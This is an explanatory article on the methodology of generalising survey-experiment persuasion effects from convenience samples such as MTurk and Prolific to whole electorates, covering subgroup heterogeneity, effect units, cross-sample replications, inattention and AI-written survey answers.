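# Transporting persuasion effect sizes from convenience samples to whole electorates

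## What it means to carry an effect from a sample to an electorate

A survey experiment on persuasion measures how much a message changes what people think. Researchers randomly assign some participants to receive the message, give the rest something unrelated, and compare the two groups' answers. The participants are often a convenience sample, people recruited because they are easy to reach, such as workers on Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, websites that pay for surveys and other small online tasks. But the conclusion is usually about a target population of voters who were not sampled. Statisticians use the term "transport" for inferring an effect in one group or setting from an estimate made in another.

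### A search-engine experiment and millions of votes

In a well-known study, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change a vote. Epstein, a psychologist, reprinted the article in *America's Digital Shield* (2024), his written testimony to a Texas Senate committee. In their largest US experiment, they paid 2,100 Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to read about a past Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same thirty pages, but the order favoured Gillard for a third of the participants, Abbott for another third and neither for the rest. After about five minutes of searching, the number of people in the two biased groups who said they would vote for the favoured candidate had risen by 37.1%.

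The researchers then offered a formula for the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn in a real election. It multiplies the share of voters with internet access by the share of those voters who are undecided, and then by the share of undecided voters whom biased rankings can sway. With values of 80%, 10% and 25%, the margin is 2%.

Epstein told the Texas senators that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. By then, a tweet by Donald Trump had changed Epstein's earlier estimate of 2.6 to 10.4 million votes in 2016 to "2.6 million to 16 million", as Kruzel (2019) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*. Epstein told the magazine Reason that his numbers combine several studies going back to 2013, but how they combine is less clear. Nicholas Diakopoulos,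 a communication and computer science professor whom Kruzel consulted, said the paper behind the earlier estimate, published online in 2017, contained too little information to judge how 25 days of searches by 95 people became millions of votes.

Even the effect measured in the sample needs careful interpretation. Before searching, 701 of the 1,400 people in the biased groups backed the candidate whom their search rankings favoured, and afterwards 961 did. Epstein and Robertson's measure divides the increase of 260 by the original 701, which gives 37.1%, but the increase is only 18.6% of all 1,400 people. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by the group AlgorithmWatch, objects that they define the measure correctly but then treat it, in their formula, as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed. The measure is roughly double that share, so it is wrong as a count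 of persuaded people. The doubling matters less when estimating a winning margin, because a voter who switches sides in a two-way race changes the margin by two votes.

More careful researchers also apply results from a sample to voters. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) combined effects measured on Prolific with the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. These estimates apply to an electorate only if chatbots would persuade its voters about as much as they persuaded the Prolific participants.

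### Random assignment and random sampling

A study can use random sampling to choose participants from the population and random assignment to choose which of them receive the message. Most survey experiments on convenience samples use only random assignment.

Suppose a woman would rate a policy 55 out of 100 after seeing an advertisement and 52 without seeing it. The effect on her is 3 points. In general, the effect of a message on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is their answer with the message and Y(0) is their answer without it. Nobody can observe this effect, because each person either sees the message or does not. But researchers can estimate an average effect by randomly assigning people to see the message or not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, party, mood and everything else. The difference between their mean answers therefore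 estimates the sample effect, which is the average treatment effect among the people in the study. The population effect is the average effect that the same treatment would have across the target population.

According to Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), randomisation secures internal validity, which is validity for the units studied, while external validity, which is validity for a broader population, depends on how researchers sampled those units. If they draw participants at random from the target population and then assign the message at random, the simple difference in means is also an unbiased estimate of the population effect. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) starts from this result.

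Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of the electorate. In the Australian-election experiment, half of them called themselves liberal and a fifth conservative, and their average age was 34. Recruiting more of them would have given a more precise estimate of the effect on the sort of person who volunteers, but it would not have made the sample representative.

### When the make-up of the sample matters

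An unrepresentative sample can still give the right answer. What matters is whether the people missing from it would have responded differently.

A subgroup effect is the average treatment effect among people who share a trait, such as an age band or a party. Effect heterogeneity is how much effects differ from person to person, and a moderator is a trait of people or circumstances that the size of the effect varies with. Familiarity with the candidates was a moderator in the Australian-election experiment. Epstein and Robertson recorded a 38.7% rise in support for the favoured candidate among people who knew little about the two politicians, and a 19.3% rise among those who knew more.

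Athey and Imbens state the general rule in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016): given an estimate of the effect for every kind of person, one can work out the average effect in any population from its composition. For groups that cover everyone without overlapping, the rule gives an identity:

population effect − sample effect = sum over groups of (population share − sample share) × group's effect

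In an invented example, 70% of the sample are graduates, compared with 40% of the electorate, and a message moves graduates by 4 points and everyone else by 2. The average effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 points in the sample and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 points in the electorate. The identity gives the gap directly as (0.4 − 0.7) × 4 + (0.6 − 0.3) × 2 = −0.6 points. With only two groups, the gap equals the difference in the graduate share (−0.3) times the difference between the two groups' effects (2 points), so it is zero if either difference is zero.

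The table keeps the same shares and changes only the invented effects.

| Effect on graduates | Effect on non-graduates | Sample effect | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −3 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

A sample with far too many graduates still gives the right effect if the message moves graduates and non-graduates equally, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong if the message backfires among non-graduates. Starting opinions do not enter the calculation. If graduates supported the policy at twice the rate of other people, the sample would badly overstate support, but its estimate of the effect would still be right as long as the message moved both groups equally.

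In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) name two situations in which a convenience sample and a population should show similar average effects. Either the effects are much the same for everybody, or they differ in ways unrelated to who ends up in the sample. For instance, a message might work far better on parents than on people without children, but the average effects should still be similar if parents are as common on Prolific as in the electorate. Researchers have run the same experiment on different samples to find out which of these situations is usual.

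The identity also requires each group's effect to be the same inside and outside the sample. Non-graduates who answer surveys for money may respond differently from other non-graduates. Suppose the message moves non-graduates in the sample by 2 points but those in the electorate by only 1. The population effect is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points, but correcting the share of graduates only lowers the estimate from 3.4 to 2.8. Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that a sample matches the population on measured traits, can correct the shares but not a difference in effects between people with the same measured traits.

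### Units, treatments, outcomes and settings

So far, this section has considered only differences between the people in the sample and those in the electorate. Methodologists recognize that a study can differ from its target in its units (here, the people), treatments, outcomes or settings. Coppock and colleagues say explicitly that their comparisons vary only the units.

*Units* are the people. For a later experiment during India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters who could read English. Most Indian voters had already decided or preferred another language.

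*Treatments* are what the participants receive. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented students should qualify for in-state college tuition. Campaigns mostly buy spots of 30 or 60 seconds, so the researchers warned that the video might overstate how persuasive human campaigners are. In the second experiment, they used real campaign advertisements of that length.

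*Outcomes* are what the researchers measure. The Mechanical Turk workers named a preferred candidate minutes after they finished searching. A campaign needs people to cast a vote, perhaps weeks later, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that they could not rule out that the effect was purely temporary.

*Settings* are the circumstances in which people receive a message. Americans reading about a past Australian election had no neighbours arguing about it and saw no rival advertisements. Most of them would not have looked up the candidates unless they were paid to. Many survey results likewise differ from those of real campaigns because people might not have seen the material on their own.

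These differences tend to occur together. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6% in the Indian experiment, which studied real voters during a live campaign, and by 37.1% in the Australian experiment, whose participants were Americans. The Indian participants also came from a different country, chose among three candidates instead of two, and already knew the politicians well (average familiarity was between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10, against 1.9 for the Americans). The comparison is good evidence that the 37.1% figure does not generalize, but it does not show how much each difference contributed to the drop. Reweighting the American sample could not have predicted the Indian result with confidence either, because none of the Americans was living through the election they were reading about, and reweighting cannot adjust for a circumstance that is the same for everyone in the sample.

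### Percentage points, scale points and standard deviations

Before anyone multiplies an effect by a number of voters, the effect has to be a share of voters. Often it is something else.

A percentage point (pp) effect on a yes-or-no question is a change in the share of people giving a particular answer. Support that goes from 50% to 53% has risen by 3 pp, or by 6% of its starting level. People have long confused the two, and Zweig uses the Indian experiment to show how much the difference matters. The favoured candidates gained 77 supporters. That is 10.6% of the 728 people who already supported them and, on average, about 6% of the people who had preferred someone else. Zweig puts it at 3% of everyone who took part, or closer to 3.6% without intermediate rounding.

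A scale-point effect is a change in an average rating. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers had more than 2,300 Americans rate their support for Trump or Harris out of 100 points and then talk with a chatbot that favoured one of them, as Science News described in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. In the same research, about one American participant in 25 (4%) went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, The Spokesman-Review reported. These two numbers are similar in size but measure different things. The average could shift by 3.9 points if everybody moved 3.9 points along the scale and nobody changed sides, so multiplying it by the number of Trump voters would not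 give the number who switched.

A standard deviation (SD) effect divides the change by the spread of people's answers, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. The spread belongs to the sample, however. If a message moves opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale, the effect is 0.15 SD in a like-minded sample with a spread of 20 points and 0.10 SD in an electorate with a spread of 30, although the message did exactly the same thing in both. (The figures are invented.)

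No fixed rate converts one unit into another. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports two effects in all three units. One openly persuasive chatbot conversation about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale and 21 pp on a yes-or-no version of one question. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034 SD, 0.05 points and 1 pp. That is about 58 pp per SD for the open conversation and about 29 for the covert persuasion. Some of that gap is probably noise, since the 1 pp estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The SD figures also come from a three-question index rather than a single question. But the rate should also vary because a yes-or-no measure registers only people who cross a line, here the one between "neutral" and "support", and how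 many cross depends on how many were near it. Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.363 scale points on their index of immigration attitudes and one of about 13 pp on the tuition question, which is a different ratio of percentage points to scale points from either effect above.

### Which electorate

"The electorate" can mean all adult citizens, registered voters, or the people who actually vote. India in 2014 had more than 800 million eligible voters, of whom somewhat more than 430 million voted. Applying the 10.6% from the Indian experiment to everyone eligible would give 85 million shifted votes, but this wrongly counts people who did not vote. Applying Zweig's 3% to the votes cast gives 13 million. Both figures are only illustrations, and both are also wrong because the participants were supposed to be undecided, while most voters were not.

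Researchers also differ in whom they recruit. Velez and colleagues began with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, but their results come only from those who agreed to try a new chatbot and kept using it. Epstein and Robertson relied on self-reports. All their Mechanical Turk participants had said in screening that they were eligible to vote, but later in the survey 2.6% answered that they were not eligible to register, and another 4.7% did not know.

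When voters and non-voters respond differently to a message, its average effect among all adults differs from its effect among voters. Zweig raises the possibility that the people most easily swayed by rankings may be those who would never vote. Suppose that 60% of adults vote, and that a message moves voters by 2 points and non-voters by 5. The effect among all adults is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 points, so even a perfect random sample of adults would overstate the 2-point effect among voters by 60%.

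## The same experiment run on different samples

Researchers can check a convenience sample by running the same experiment, with the same messages and questions, on that sample and on one built to represent the country. If the average effects differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be who took part, how carefully they answered, or what changed between the two dates.

### Three comparisons with national samples

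In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (2015), Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and colleagues compared 20 experiments on Mechanical Turk (MTurk) with the same experiments on national probability samples, for which a survey firm selects people at random instead of accepting volunteers. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.75, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one.

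*Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock 2018) repeated 12 experiments on MTurk that had earlier been run on national samples. Their subjects included gun control, immigration, the death penalty and free trade. Most of the messages argued for a policy position, and they moved opinion by about 0.2 SD. MTurk workers took part between January and September 2015 and were paid $1 for each survey, which took five to ten minutes. The experiments yielded 40 pairs of effects, and the national and MTurk estimates had a correlation of 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the national samples, 18 were also significant on MTurk, all in the same direction.

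Coppock also paid to repeat three of the experiments on a new national sample. The ten effects estimated from it correlated at 0.96 with the MTurk estimates and at 0.85 with the estimates from the original national samples. Ten effects are too few to conclude much from that difference, but there is no sign that the MTurk results were the outlier.

A smaller comparison was less reassuring. Krupnikov and Levine (2014), in *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity*, ran four sets of parallel experiments on students, MTurk workers and a national sample from the polling firm YouGov. In most of them, theory predicted that some subgroups would respond differently from others. The students and the YouGov respondents largely behaved as predicted once the researchers accounted for subgroups, but the MTurk workers did not. Coppock calculated from their data that the MTurk and YouGov effects correlated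 at only 0.41.

But Coppock also found an error in the program Krupnikov and Levine used to compare samples. As first published, six of their nine comparisons between MTurk and YouGov showed a significant difference at the 5% level. In their corrigendum, only one does, for a news article with an estimated effect of 1.08 on MTurk and 0.23 on YouGov. Many of the other estimates have standard errors as large as the effects. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so 0.41 probably understates how well the samples agreed. Still, the weakest agreement came from the study focused on messages whose effects differ between people, which is where one would expect a convenience sample to mislead.

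Effects can be highly correlated across samples and still differ in size. If every effect on MTurk were exactly half the national one, the correlation would be 1. *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock 2021) reports that in Coppock's 40 pairs, the median MTurk estimate was 66% of the original. That gap matters to anyone who wants to multiply an effect by a number of voters. Some of it may be exaggeration in the original studies, because researchers and journals prefer striking results, and in that case the MTurk estimate would be the better one.

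### Subgroup effects in 27 pairs of experiments

Average effects can be similar across samples because people respond in much the same way or because MTurk happens to have the right mix of people. Coppock and colleagues looked at subgroups to find out which. Their 27 pairs of experiments came from the collections that Mullinix and Coppock had already assembled, so the study examines much the same evidence more closely but does not independently confirm it.

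Most of the original experiments used KnowledgePanel, whose members the survey firm GfK recruits by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to sampled addresses, giving internet access to those who lack it. The replications used MTurk. Together the pairs contain 101,745 survey responses. According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* (2026), that total counts each person once for every experiment in their survey wave, and the analyses use 69,599 observations. The errata change no estimate or conclusion.

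The researchers sorted participants by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. Each trait had two or three categories, which made 16 overlapping subgroups. They estimated the effect on every subgroup in every experiment, once for the national sample and once for the MTurk sample. Some studies had not recorded every trait, which left 393 pairs of subgroup effects.

They then took one subgroup at a time, such as women, and checked whether the experiments with large effects on women in the national sample also had large effects on women on MTurk. They fitted a line to the pairs of estimates. A slope of 1 would mean that the national effect rises by one unit for each one-unit rise in the MTurk effect. Ordinary regression makes the slope too shallow when the estimates on the horizontal axis are noisy, so they used Deming regression, which allows for error in both sets of estimates.

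The 16 slopes ran from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates. Only the confidence interval for conservatives (0.52 to 0.99) excluded 1. Slopes below 1 mean that effects were, if anything, slightly larger on MTurk than in the national samples, whereas Coppock's median of 66% suggests they were smaller. The slopes and the median come from different calculations on overlapping sets of experiments, and neither is safe to use as a general correction factor.

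Next the researchers compared subgroups within each experiment. The subgroups that responded most in the national sample usually did not respond most on MTurk. Ten of the 27 slopes were negative, and they ranged overall from −57.93 to 4.74.

Both results can be true. Suppose message A moves everybody by 5 points and message B by 1, and each estimate contains a little noise.

| Message | Subgroup | Effect in national sample | Effect on MTurk |
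|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| A | Men | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| B | Women | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| B | Men | 1.1 | 0.8 |

For both messages, women's effects are similar in the two samples (5.2 and 4.9 for one message, 0.9 and 1.2 for the other), and so are men's. Within message A, however, the effect is larger for women in the national sample and larger for men on MTurk, because the two groups' effects differ only by noise. The slopes in the real data are erratic for the same reason. When the subgroup effects in an experiment are nearly equal, a line fitted through them can have almost any slope.

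Coppock and colleagues found that most subgroup effects were close to the experiment's average. If groups had differed a lot and MTurk had just happened to have a lucky mix of them, the same groups should instead have shown the largest effects in both samples. Coppock and colleagues concluded that effects differed little between people, which fits a wider theory that people with different starting opinions update by similar amounts when they receive the same information.

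The tables in Coppock and colleagues' supplementary appendix (2018) include good examples of both patterns. In an experiment by Chong and Druckman, all the subgroup effects in the national sample fell between 0.68 and 0.89 SD. An experiment by Bergan was very different:

| Subgroup | Effect in national sample (SD) | Effect on MTurk (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Moderates | −0.01 | 0.25 |
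| Conservatives | −0.72 | −0.48 |

The treatment pushed liberals and conservatives in opposite directions in both samples, but liberals made up 57% of the MTurk sample and only 29% of the national one. Weighting the three groups by size gives an average effect of about +0.25 SD on MTurk and −0.15 SD in the national sample. The national average is too noisy to distinguish from zero, but someone who saw only the MTurk average would have concluded that the treatment worked.

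### What the comparisons could have missed

Of the 393 pairs of subgroup effects, 59 (15%) differed significantly between the samples. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the 59 differences are probably real. But they are not independent, because each person belongs to several subgroups and a single experiment with a different average effect on MTurk could account for as many as 16 of them.

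None of the 393 pairs had two significant effects with opposite signs. This is reassuring about large reversals, but small subgroups rarely produce significant effects at all. The problem is clearest for older people. MTurk had so few workers over 60 that the Bergan replication included only 16, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on them ran from −0.98 to 1.28 SD. Several other replications included between 11 and 56. Older people are a large part of most electorates, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether older MTurk workers respond like older voters.

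Coppock and colleagues also tested, in each experiment, whether the whole pattern of subgroup differences varied between the samples. It varied significantly in 2 of the 27. They warn that this test may have had little power in some experiments, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference, and they are confident that larger samples would reveal differences. But they argue that a difference that takes such a large sample to detect cannot be very big. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a message works, but a difference of half a point between groups could matter for a forecast of votes in a close election.

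The traits were coarse as well. "Nonwhite" was a single category, and no comparison covered how interested people were in politics or how much they already knew about the issue. Messages might affect people differently depending on traits that nobody measured. Coppock's earlier study included a test that doesn't require measuring traits. It subtracts the average effect from the treated group's answers, then compares their distribution with the control group's. If the message moved everyone equally, the two distributions should have the same shape.

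This test found effects that varied from person to person in 1 of the 40 comparisons in the original studies and 8 of the 40 on MTurk, before correction for multiple testing. Most of the MTurk samples were larger, which makes variation easier to detect and may partly explain the higher count. In Coppock's simulations, a test with 500 people per group had about an 80% chance of detecting effects that varied by 0.2 SD, and about a 60% chance if they varied by 0.1 SD. The average effect was only about 0.2 SD, so a message could work three times as well on some people (0.3 SD) as on others (0.1 SD) and the test would still have a fair chance of missing the difference.

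Even the national samples are only stand-ins for the electorate. Coppock and colleagues ran all their comparisons online with US residents. Coppock cites response rates of 9% for telephone surveys and notes that a probability sample represents the population only if respondents do not differ in some important way from nonrespondents. Hartman and Jessee, in *Generalizing Experimental Results*, make the same objection to comparisons between MTurk and national samples, since both consist of people who agree to answer surveys. A message that works equally well on both groups may work differently on people who never take surveys.

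### Attention on newer panels

The early MTurk replications agreed with national samples, which supported two conclusions. The first was that Americans of different ages and parties responded similarly to these messages, and there is little reason to think this has changed. The second was that MTurk supplied real people who read the questions, but this can change from year to year as the site changes.

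Much of the newer research on survey panels compares levels of opinion rather than treatment effects. Gallup compared 6,178 respondents from six opt-in panels with established benchmarks. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares Prolific participants with a sample from the polling firm Ipsos. A panel that misestimates the level of an opinion may still estimate a treatment effect accurately.

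Peyton and colleagues ran 33 replications of 12 older experiments between March and July 2020 on Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents that Coppock and McClellan (2019) had assessed as an alternative to MTurk. Each weekly sample had about 1,000 Americans and used quotas to match the census on basic demographics. Of the 69 effects that could be compared with earlier estimates, 65 had the same sign, and those 65 were on average 73% as large.

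The average hides a large difference between kinds of experiment. Forty-one of the effects came from a single conjoint experiment, in which people compare descriptions of immigrants whose traits vary at random, and these were 87% as large as before. The others included question wordings, framings and corrections of false news stories, which are closer to political persuasion. According to *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*, the 24 of these that kept their sign were only 48% as large. That figure would be lower if it included the four that changed sign.

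Peyton and colleagues suspected inattention. Someone who skips the message cannot respond to it, so a sample's effect is a mixture:

sample effect = attentive share × effect on attentive people + inattentive share × effect on inattentive people

Inattention probably explains only part of the shortfall. If the treatment has no effect on inattentive people, dividing the sample effect by the attentive share gives the effect on attentive people. About 70% of Lucid respondents passed attention checks in that period, and 73% divided by 0.70 is 104%, which would account for the whole shortfall. But the earlier samples must also have included some inattentive people, and the same calculation for the 24 other effects gives only 69%.

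In one experiment that aimed to change trust in government, participants answered an attention check before the treatment. The effect was 0.39 SD among those who passed and 0.08 SD, indistinguishable from zero, among those who failed. It was also close to zero among people on mobile phones, compared with 0.52 SD among everyone else. Only 19% of the Lucid participants passed this check, compared with 87% of an MTurk sample in 2017. In a separate Lucid survey, half the respondents said they had arrived from an online game. Of those, 38% passed an easy check, compared with 82% of the rest.

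Excluding inattentive people leaves unknown how the message would have affected them if they had paid attention. People who pass a check may differ from other people in ways that also affect how they respond to the message. Getting the others to pay attention was also difficult. When the researchers told 410 people that they had failed a check and should reread the instructions carefully, only 17 passed on the second attempt. An estimate from attentive participants therefore describes the message's effect on the sort of person who pays attention in surveys.

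### Representative panels and careful panels

*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison of platforms. Stagnaro and colleagues gave one survey to 13,053 people and found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely but often had less careful respondents. The following details are from a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website. The Lucid and Forthright panels matched the 2020 American National Election Studies best, but about 70% of their respondents used mobile phones, compared with under 10% elsewhere. Respondents on Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect were among the most careful. MTurk without extra screening did badly on almost every measure. Two attention checks at the start of the survey raised the average validity score from 0.771 to 0.822 with little loss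 of representativeness.

The survey contained two classic experiments. One asked about spending on either "welfare" or the poor, and the other described the same risky choice in terms of either gains or losses. Both average effects appeared in all nine samples, much as expected from the older studies. But the effect of the "welfare" wording differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples, and weighting the other samples did not reproduce those differences.

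Similar responses from Democrats and Republicans in a convenience sample are therefore weaker evidence that the sample's mix of parties does not matter for transporting an effect. A researcher who drew that conclusion in the "welfare" experiment would have been wrong. One possible reason the parties looked alike is that some participants misreported who they were, which could also explain why the less representative samples lacked some familiar relations between demographics and political views. If a fifth of a panel's "Republicans" are not Republicans, the party difference will look smaller than it is. This is less of a problem for the conclusion of Coppock and colleagues, because they also found little variation in the national samples.

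The trade-off also complicates comparisons between platforms. If a message has a larger effect on Prolific than on Lucid, Prolific's users may be unusually persuadable, or Lucid's users may not have read the message. Weighting by age and party cannot separate the two explanations.

Professional respondents, who take surveys often, were more common in the less representative samples in the nine-platform comparison, but they also gave more valid answers, so removing them would not obviously improve an estimate. Their familiarity with experiments may weaken effects, as Chandler and colleagues argued in *Non-Naïve Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015). It might also strengthen them if experienced participants more accurately guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect.

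Running an experiment on two samples is a poor way to detect demand effects. KnowledgePanel members, like MTurk workers, take surveys regularly. If both groups are equally inclined to give the answers they think researchers want, both estimates will be too high by the same amount, and comparing them won't reveal the bias.

Dropout can do more damage than any of these, because it can undo random assignment. If a long or irritating message drives away more people after assignment than the control task does, the remaining groups are no longer alike. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that dropout from the same study, run on four platforms in February 2024, ranged from about 2% on Prolific to 74% on Pollfish. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which recruited 76,977 people in the UK through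 Prolific, lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held in a reanalysis that assumed those who left had not changed their minds.

### Answers written by AI

Participants can now have a language model answer for them, which they couldn't do at the time of the early comparisons. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran a five-minute survey on both Prolific and MTurk, open only to US participants with approval rates above 98%. Its detection methods flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants as AI users. The samples were small (50 and 49 people), so the Prolific figure represents four people and could easily be several points off, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean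 that some were working together or were the same person.

The high approval rates did not help much, and *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* offers a reason. MTurk screens workers mainly by how often employers have rejected their work, but academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes. An account can therefore give worthless answers in study after study and keep a good record.

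AI-written answers can shrink or inflate a treatment effect, depending on how the language model responds to the message. If the model never receives the message, or gives the same answer regardless, it dilutes the effect as an inattentive person does. But a model that receives the message will process all of it, and may give the answer that the message seems to invite. As an invented example, suppose a message moves people by 3 points and 20% of the answers come from AI. If the AI answers do not shift, the estimate falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. If they shift by 8 points, it rises to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 points. The share of AI-written answers is therefore not enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, and attention checks may not help, because a model can pass them.

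Some persuasion researchers now screen for AI directly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on how warnings about bias affect a chatbot's persuasiveness, excluded respondents who admitted to being AI agents. It also excluded those who solved an optional programming task at the end of the survey in under seven seconds; people rarely attempt the task. Peyton and colleagues advise placing attention checks before the treatment, because the treatment can influence who passes a later one. The programming task carries the same risk in principle, although a warning about chatbot bias seems unlikely to affect who can solve it that quickly.

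## How far different kinds of people respond alike

MTurk and national samples gave similar average effects largely because most subgroups responded to a message about equally. Coppock argues that this pattern holds for political persuasion in general. If he is right, the make-up of a sample seldom matters much, and researchers can often apply an effect size from a convenience sample to an electorate without knowing exactly who took part.

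### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people who disagree about a policy all move towards the information they receive, and by similar small amounts. They stay about as far apart as before, so a graph of the two sides' opinions with and without the message would show two parallel lines. In a 2021 draft of the book, he estimates that an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding usually shifts opinion by around 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

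Coppock accepts that the strong form of the claim, that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. A large enough experiment could tell a 3 pp effect on Democrats from a 5 pp effect on Republicans, but he thinks such differences rarely matter politically. The weak form is that messages do not backfire, meaning that no group moves away from the information while another moves towards it. None of the experiments in the book found a backfire. Other researchers have reported some, but Coppock calls backfire "rare to nonexistent".

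The weak form guarantees only that the direction of an effect carries over to another electorate. If every group moves in the same direction, so will any electorate made up of those groups. How well the size carries over depends on how similar the groups' effects are. If the effects among Democrats and Republicans are 3 and 5 percentage points, the average across both groups must lie between 3 and 5 points, whatever their proportions.

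The claim applies to facts and arguments meant to push opinion in a particular direction, but not to group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions.

Coppock first assembled the evidence in his doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), which covers 20 survey experiments with an average effect of 0.21 SD. The effects on more and less educated people correlated at 0.95, although the two groups' starting opinions correlated at only 0.29. In one experiment, MTurk workers read six arguments either for or against the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law, and the two groups ended up 1.07 points apart on a seven-point scale. An algorithm then searched for people with any combination of age, gender, race, education, party and other traits who responded unusually, and its estimates all stayed close to 1.07. But the algorithm pulls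 estimated differences towards zero to avoid false discoveries, so it could miss modest ones. It could also miss differences linked to a trait nobody measured, though Coppock finds it implausible that an important trait would be unrelated to everything he did measure.

### The flat-tax op-ed

Coppock's opening example is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. The treatment group read a 1,000-word Wall Street Journal op-ed in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, proposed a 14.5% flat tax. The control group read no op-ed. Both groups rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The results cover 860 MTurk workers and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers.

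| Sample | Party | Effect on seven-point scale | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | Republicans | 1.13 | 0.20 |
| MTurk | Democrats | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Policy professionals | Republicans | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Policy professionals | Democrats | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Without the op-ed, the parties differed by more than a point on MTurk and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. Coppock considers the results clear evidence of persuasion in parallel because all four effects are positive and roughly similar.

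On MTurk, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. The difference of 0.59 points is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If 70% of the partisans in a sample were Democrats, the average effect would be 0.72 points. In an electorate with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, it would be 0.84 points, about a sixth higher.

Any mix of MTurk Democrats and Republicans would average at least 0.54, but both groups of professionals moved less than that. The difference between the samples is not statistically significant within either party alone, but the pattern is what one would expect if people who work in policy had already heard the arguments, which weighting by party would not correct for.

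### The Bayesian account

Coppock explains parallel movement with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If A is a claim and B is a piece of evidence, then

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / [P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]

P(A) is the person's belief in A before seeing B. The probabilities of seeing B if A is true and if A is false describe how the person interprets the evidence.

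A 2019 draft of the book applies the formula to an imaginary sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. The sceptic reads a scientific report that the earth is warming, but thinks scientists would be 99% likely to write it if climate change were real and 98% likely if it were not. The sceptic's belief moves in the direction of the evidence, but only from 1% to 1.01%.

People who interpret evidence identically can still change their beliefs by different amounts. Suppose three people think a report is 1.5 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance moves to 60%, someone who started at 10% moves to 14.3%, and someone who started at 90% moves to 93.1%. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by 1.5, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on where they started.

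In another version of the model, people average their best guess with the evidence. If two people's guesses are 20 and 80, and both give a 10% weight to evidence pointing to 50, they move in opposite directions, to 23 and 77, without any bias. The political scientist Larry Bartels argued that unbiased partisans should converge over time, and that parallel movement is therefore a sign of bias. Coppock answered that political news is usually good or bad for a candidate and rarely points to a correct level of support, so both sides can reasonably move the same way.

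Coppock shows that Bayes' rule can accommodate an effect of any size or sign, depending on how people interpret evidence. It therefore cannot predict that a message will work equally well on people missing from a sample. Because the observed effects are similar, he infers that people must interpret messages similarly if they are Bayesian at all.

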